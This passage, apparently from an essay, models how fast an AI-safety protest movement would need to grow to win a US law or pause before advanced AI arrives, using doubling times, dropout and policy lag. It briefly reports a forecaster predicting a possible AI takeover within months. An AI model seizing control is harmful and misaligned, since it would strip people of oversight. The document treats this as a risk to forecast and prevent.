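All three doubling times have some precedent. The nuclear freeze movement doubled about every five to six weeks between its first conference and its 1982 rally. The number of groups opposing data centres doubled in just under three months. Pledges for the march on Washington grew more slowly in the spring of 2026, at a rate that would double them in five to seven months. The pledges are the closest of the three to an AI protest, so the six-month column is the most cautious starting point. However, the pledge figures predate Coxon's resignation.

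### Adding the policy lag

To keep the arithmetic simple, the rough odds drawn from earlier movements can be reduced to a 10% chance that a binding US law passes three months after the peak, 25% that it passes after 21 months, 25% after six years and 40% that it never passes. Starting from 5,000 people in October 2026, the chances of having a law in time are:

| Doubling time | Date of reaching 1 million | Law by end of 2027 | By end of 2029 | By end of 2035 |
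| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | June 2027 | 10% | 35% | 60% |
| 3 months | September 2028 | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| 6 months | August 2030 | 0% | 0% | 35% |

The zeros come from using single dates for the lag. A small chance would be more realistic, since a legislature can act before a movement peaks. The table also assumes that the movement reaches a million, which most movements never do.

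To combine the columns, a forecaster needs a probability for each deadline. For example, someone who gives 40% to the end of 2027, 30% to the end of 2029 and 30% to the end of 2035 would get a 21% chance of a law in time with three-month doubling. If that person thinks the movement has a 10% chance of ever reaching a million, multiplying the two gives an overall chance of about 2%.

### Three routes to a law or a pause

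The formula describes the route of steady growth. It assumes that newcomers keep outnumbering the people who leave, that organisers can handle the newcomers and that opposition doesn't grow as quickly. Protests in San Francisco have shown little sign of such growth so far. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that about two dozen people protested outside a technology conference there on 17 September 2026. About two dozen also came to the walkout rally outside OpenAI's office there five weeks later.

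If a shock such as an AI disaster raised participation from 5,000 to 100,000 in a few weeks, that would equal 4.3 doublings, or 13 months of growth at a three-month doubling time. But if nine in ten of those people then stopped participating, the remaining 10,000 would represent only three months of growth. A shock therefore helps most where legislators already have a bill, as they did in New York in June 2020, and can pass it before participation falls.

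Attention alone isn't enough of a shock to bring out large crowds quickly. The San Francisco protest on 17 September, only nine days after Coxon's resignation, was small, whereas George Floyd's death brought out huge crowds within two weeks. Floyd's death was a visible killing by police officers, whom local governments employed and could discipline, while Coxon warned of something that hadn't happened. Nobody can control when a suitable disaster occurs. If one has a 30% chance of occurring each year, there is about a one-in-three chance of it by the end of 2027 and two in three by the end of 2029. The disaster might also come from the capability that campaigners wanted to prevent.

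Concern has to spread to far fewer people if they are well placed, such as researchers at an AI company. Going from ten resignations to 500 takes 5.6 doublings, which is less than six months at one doubling a month. This route assumes that the company can't easily replace the people who leave, which becomes less likely as AI takes over their work. Once a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher, it would by definition rather lose its human researchers than its AI. A strike would then do the company little harm, so researchers would lose this leverage by the time that capability arrives. Staff would still have some influence through what they could tell the public.

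Legislators are another small group. A US bill usually needs 218 votes in the House, 60 in the Senate and the president's signature to become law, so 279 people in all. If the president vetoes it, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers, or 357 people when everyone votes. Persuading them directly could be much faster than waiting for a march of a million people, but they have to care more about AI than about the companies' objections and money.

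The best outcomes that each route could plausibly reach are:

| Route | By end of 2027 | By end of 2029 | By end of 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady growth | Voluntary promises by companies | National law, if growth or Congress is unusually fast | National law and possibly a treaty |
| Jump after a shock | State law or a narrow federal law, if a bill is ready | Broad national law | Treaty, if enough newcomers stay |
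| Company staff | Delay or pause at one or more companies | The same, if the companies still need them | Mainly warnings to the public |
| Legislators | Narrow federal law | Licensing of advanced AI | Treaty, if other governments agree |

No route makes a treaty likely by the end of 2027. If Lifland is right that a deal with China is probably necessary, a domestic win before then would matter mostly because it would give more time to negotiate one.

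The routes can also work together. A few hundred employees who explain a danger after a public incident may persuade legislators faster than either the employees or the incident could alone.

### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time shows where better evidence would help. Suppose the number of participants starts at 5,000 and doubles every three months until it reaches a million, and a law follows 21 months later. The law would then come after 44 months, in June 2030.

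| Input changed | Low and high values | Months until the law | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current participants | 12,000 or 1,200 | 40 or 50 | 10 |
| Target | 100,000 or 12 million | 34 or 55 | 21 |
| Doubling time | 1 month or 6 months | 29 or 67 | 38 |
| Policy lag | 3 months or 6 years | 26 or 95 | 69 |

The time available varies even more. From October 2026, it is about 14 months to the end of 2027 and 110 months to the end of 2035, a difference of 96 months. The answer therefore depends more on which AI forecast is right than on any fact about the movement.

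The starting number of participants matters least, because a tenfold error in it amounts to only 3.3 doublings. Counting crowds is still worthwhile, since repeated counts are the only way to measure the doubling time. A campaign that shortens the policy lag from 21 months to three, for instance by helping legislators draft a bill in advance, gains 18 months. To gain as much from turnout at a three-month doubling time, it would need 64 times as many participants now.

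### Errors in the growth rate

A reliable growth rate for protest attendance needs at least three counts made by the same method, preferably for events with the same organiser and a similar demand. About two dozen people protested in San Francisco on 17 September, and about a thousand marched in London on 21 November. Treating those figures as one series would give a doubling time of 12 days and a million marchers by late March 2027, but the crowds were in different countries, so the difference between them isn't growth. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that London's next large AI protest, on 5 December, drew only hundreds. That doesn't prove a decline either, because PauseAI organised the November march, while Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK organised the December protest.

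Ignoring dropout also makes growth look too fast. If each participant brings in one newcomer every three months and nobody leaves, participation doubles in that time. If half of the existing participants leave while the newcomers join, participation grows by only 50% and takes just over five months to double. The wait for a million participants rises from 23 months to 39. A campaign is probably making this error if its lists of new members keep growing while its events stay the same size.

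Saturation, or running out of people willing to join, slows a movement only slightly at first but eventually stops its growth. Suppose the only people who would ever march are the 2.7 million US adults who rank AI as the biggest issue. If growth slows in proportion as this pool empties, reaching a million marchers takes 25 months instead of 23. If only 1.2 million people would ever march, it takes 31 months. Neither pool could produce 12 million marchers, however short the early doubling time was. Organisers could notice saturation long before turnout stops growing, because they would have to contact more and more people to find each newcomer.

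Treating one forecast as the deadline is a mistake. A campaigner who adopted Kokotajlo's 50% date in August would have planned for the end of 2028, but by November that plan would have been too slow by his own updated forecast. If a single new report can make a sensible plan hopeless, the planner should have used several dates from the start.

### When AI progress raises alarm

AI progress can raise public alarm, so the time needed and the time left are linked. Lambert credits earlier events with preparing the public for Coxon's warning, including an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. They also included a scientific advance, OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If such advances continue, participation could double faster in the years when the least time is left.

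The flat trend in Pew's polls since 2023 suggests that public concern is only weakly linked to AI capabilities. People respond to what they can see, and companies may use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them. METR's report on Anthropic is an example, since much of the evidence that alarmed forecasters is still secret. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano responded to the new evidence by predicting a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months and calling for a pause. Such a warning can influence insiders long before ordinary voters notice any change.

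A forecaster can include the link by using a different doubling time for each deadline. Suppose participation doubles every month if the dangerous capability is due by the end of 2027, every three months if it is due by the end of 2029, and every six months if it is due by the end of 2035. With the earlier weights of 40%, 30% and 30%, the chance of a law in time falls from 21% to about 18%, still assuming that the movement reaches a million. Faster growth helps a little in the early case, but hardly any time is left for the policy lag. In the late case, alarm spreads more slowly, so the movement loses time it could have used. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a campaign can't rely on frightening progress to make it succeed in time.

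A movement can also give itself more time by slowing AI development. Anthropic's training delay gained only two or three days. An effective one-year pause across the industry would let a movement that doubles every three months grow sixteenfold before development resumed. But the pause might also calm the public, which would slow that growth.
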